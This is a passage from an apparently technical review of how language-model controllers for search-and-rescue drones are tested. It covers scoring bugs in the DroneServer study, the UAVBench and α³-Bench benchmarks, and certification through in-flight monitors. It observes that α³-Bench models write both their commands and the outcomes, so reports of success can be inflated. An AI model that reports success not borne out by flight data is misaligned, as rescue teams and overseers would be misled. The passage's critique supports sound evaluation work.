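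Their own study shows why the software and the scoring need tests too. The library that reads the drone's battery should have returned a number between 0 and 1, but with one version of the autopilot it returned 77 for a battery at 77%. DroneServer's limits for automatic return or landing were 0.25 and 0.10, so the reading could never have fallen far enough to trigger either. The researchers discovered the fault when they added a battery check before each flight, and they then corrected the conversion. A simulated flight with a draining battery would also have exposed it.

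The scoring program had also required the drone to come within 15 m of its target, but the server's tool reported the drone as "arrived" at 20 m. A model that relied on the tool could therefore report success and fail the test. The researchers changed the scoring limit to 20 m, which affected three of the reported trials.

Some failures on longer missions had a similar cause. The tools described the state of the whole mission when the software was tracking only the current leg, and the models acted on these descriptions. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that keeps the record should also report the mission's status. A team should read the messages the software sent to the model before blaming the model for losing track of a search.

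### Simulators and benchmarks

The simulator in the DroneServer study runs the real autopilot software with a simulated aircraft, an arrangement called *software-in-the-loop*. Crase and colleagues also used it and point out that switching from the simulated drone to a real one can be as simple as changing a network address. They propose running each new order in simulation before sending it to the aircraft, even mid-flight.

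Rehearsing the mission in a simulator would catch a drone that climbs forever. Rehearsal suits a model that writes its whole program in advance, because the simulator can then run faster than real time. If the model chooses each step during the flight, rehearsing a half-hour search takes half an hour, and the deadline passes before the drone takes off. Even after a successful rehearsal, the model may act differently the next time.

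Larger benchmarks test many more situations but are further removed from actual flight. In *UAVBench*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2025) used language models to generate 50,000 flight scenarios and 50,000 multiple-choice questions about them, then tested 32 models. The best, Qwen3 235B, averaged 76.5% on planning, coordination and resources, compared with 89.8% on physics and perception. Its lowest score in the planning group was 71.5%, on managing energy and other resources, a skill that a search controller needs to return home.

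The benchmark's ranking may be unreliable because each answer was limited to 16 tokens, which could have cut off models that explain before they answer. The limit may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 48.2% on planning, well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 67.8%.

The same researchers moved from questions to whole missions in Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026), in *α³-Bench*. Each model receives a starting situation and writes a conversation of 8 to 12 turns between the drone's controller and its operator, ending with the final state of the mission. The score combines six measures:

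| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mission completed, in a valid format | 30% |
| Safety rules followed | 20% |
| Commands matched by suitable results | 20% |
| Quality of the conversation | 15% |
| Handling of a poor network | 10% |
| Economy with text and commands | 5% |

Of the 16 models in the results table, 13 scored a perfect 1.000 for completing the mission, and all 16 scored 1.000 for matching commands with results. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear because the models wrote both the commands and what happened next, and a model is unlikely to describe a drone ignoring its commands. In the DroneServer trials, real autopilot software responded to the models' commands.

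The overall scores range from 0.174 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 0.976 for ChatGPT-4o. Most of that spread has little to do with flying performance. For example, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.986 on the six measures, but an adjustment for invalid or missing conversations and repeated attempts lowered its overall score to 0.514. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score is 0.963 in the results table but 0.460 in the text.

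| Benchmark | What the model does | Does it measure progress? | Does it measure timeliness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAVBench | Answers multiple-choice questions | No | Only as a subject of some questions |
| α³-Bench | Writes a mission as a conversation | No; it scores completion only | It records how long the model takes to write, but scores no mission deadlines |
| DroneServer's ten missions | Commands real autopilot software in simulation | It checks completion against flight data | It records decision times, but none of the missions has a deadline |

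α³-Bench classes the network as poor when its delay exceeds 40 milliseconds, among other conditions. That threshold is far shorter than the seconds a model takes to choose a command, so a good score on the benchmark doesn't show that a controller can cope with slow answers.

A rescue team therefore can't use any of these scores as evidence that a controller can accurately report how much ground it has seen or will return by half past two. The team could adapt the DroneServer missions, which include a 16-waypoint survey, by adding a deadline, fog on one leg and a required progress report every minute. The models' reports would have to match the simulator's record.

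### Certification

A complete verification table doesn't certify a controller. Ramos Silva and Burke tested their safeguards extensively, but they still call certification an open problem for a commander that can respond differently to the same situation.

The most plausible approach for now is the one Fenn and colleagues described, in which a monitor checks the AI component during flight. For the search drone, this is more promising for the requirements on closed zones and deadlines than for those on progress reports.

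The 299 missions support a success rate of 99%, which still allows one late return in every hundred flights. That may be acceptable if a late return only wastes a battery, but not if a helicopter is waiting for the airspace, so test statistics alone can't show whether the controller is acceptable. The team should agree on the methods and pass marks with the aviation authority before testing starts, because the authority may want evidence that simulation can't provide.
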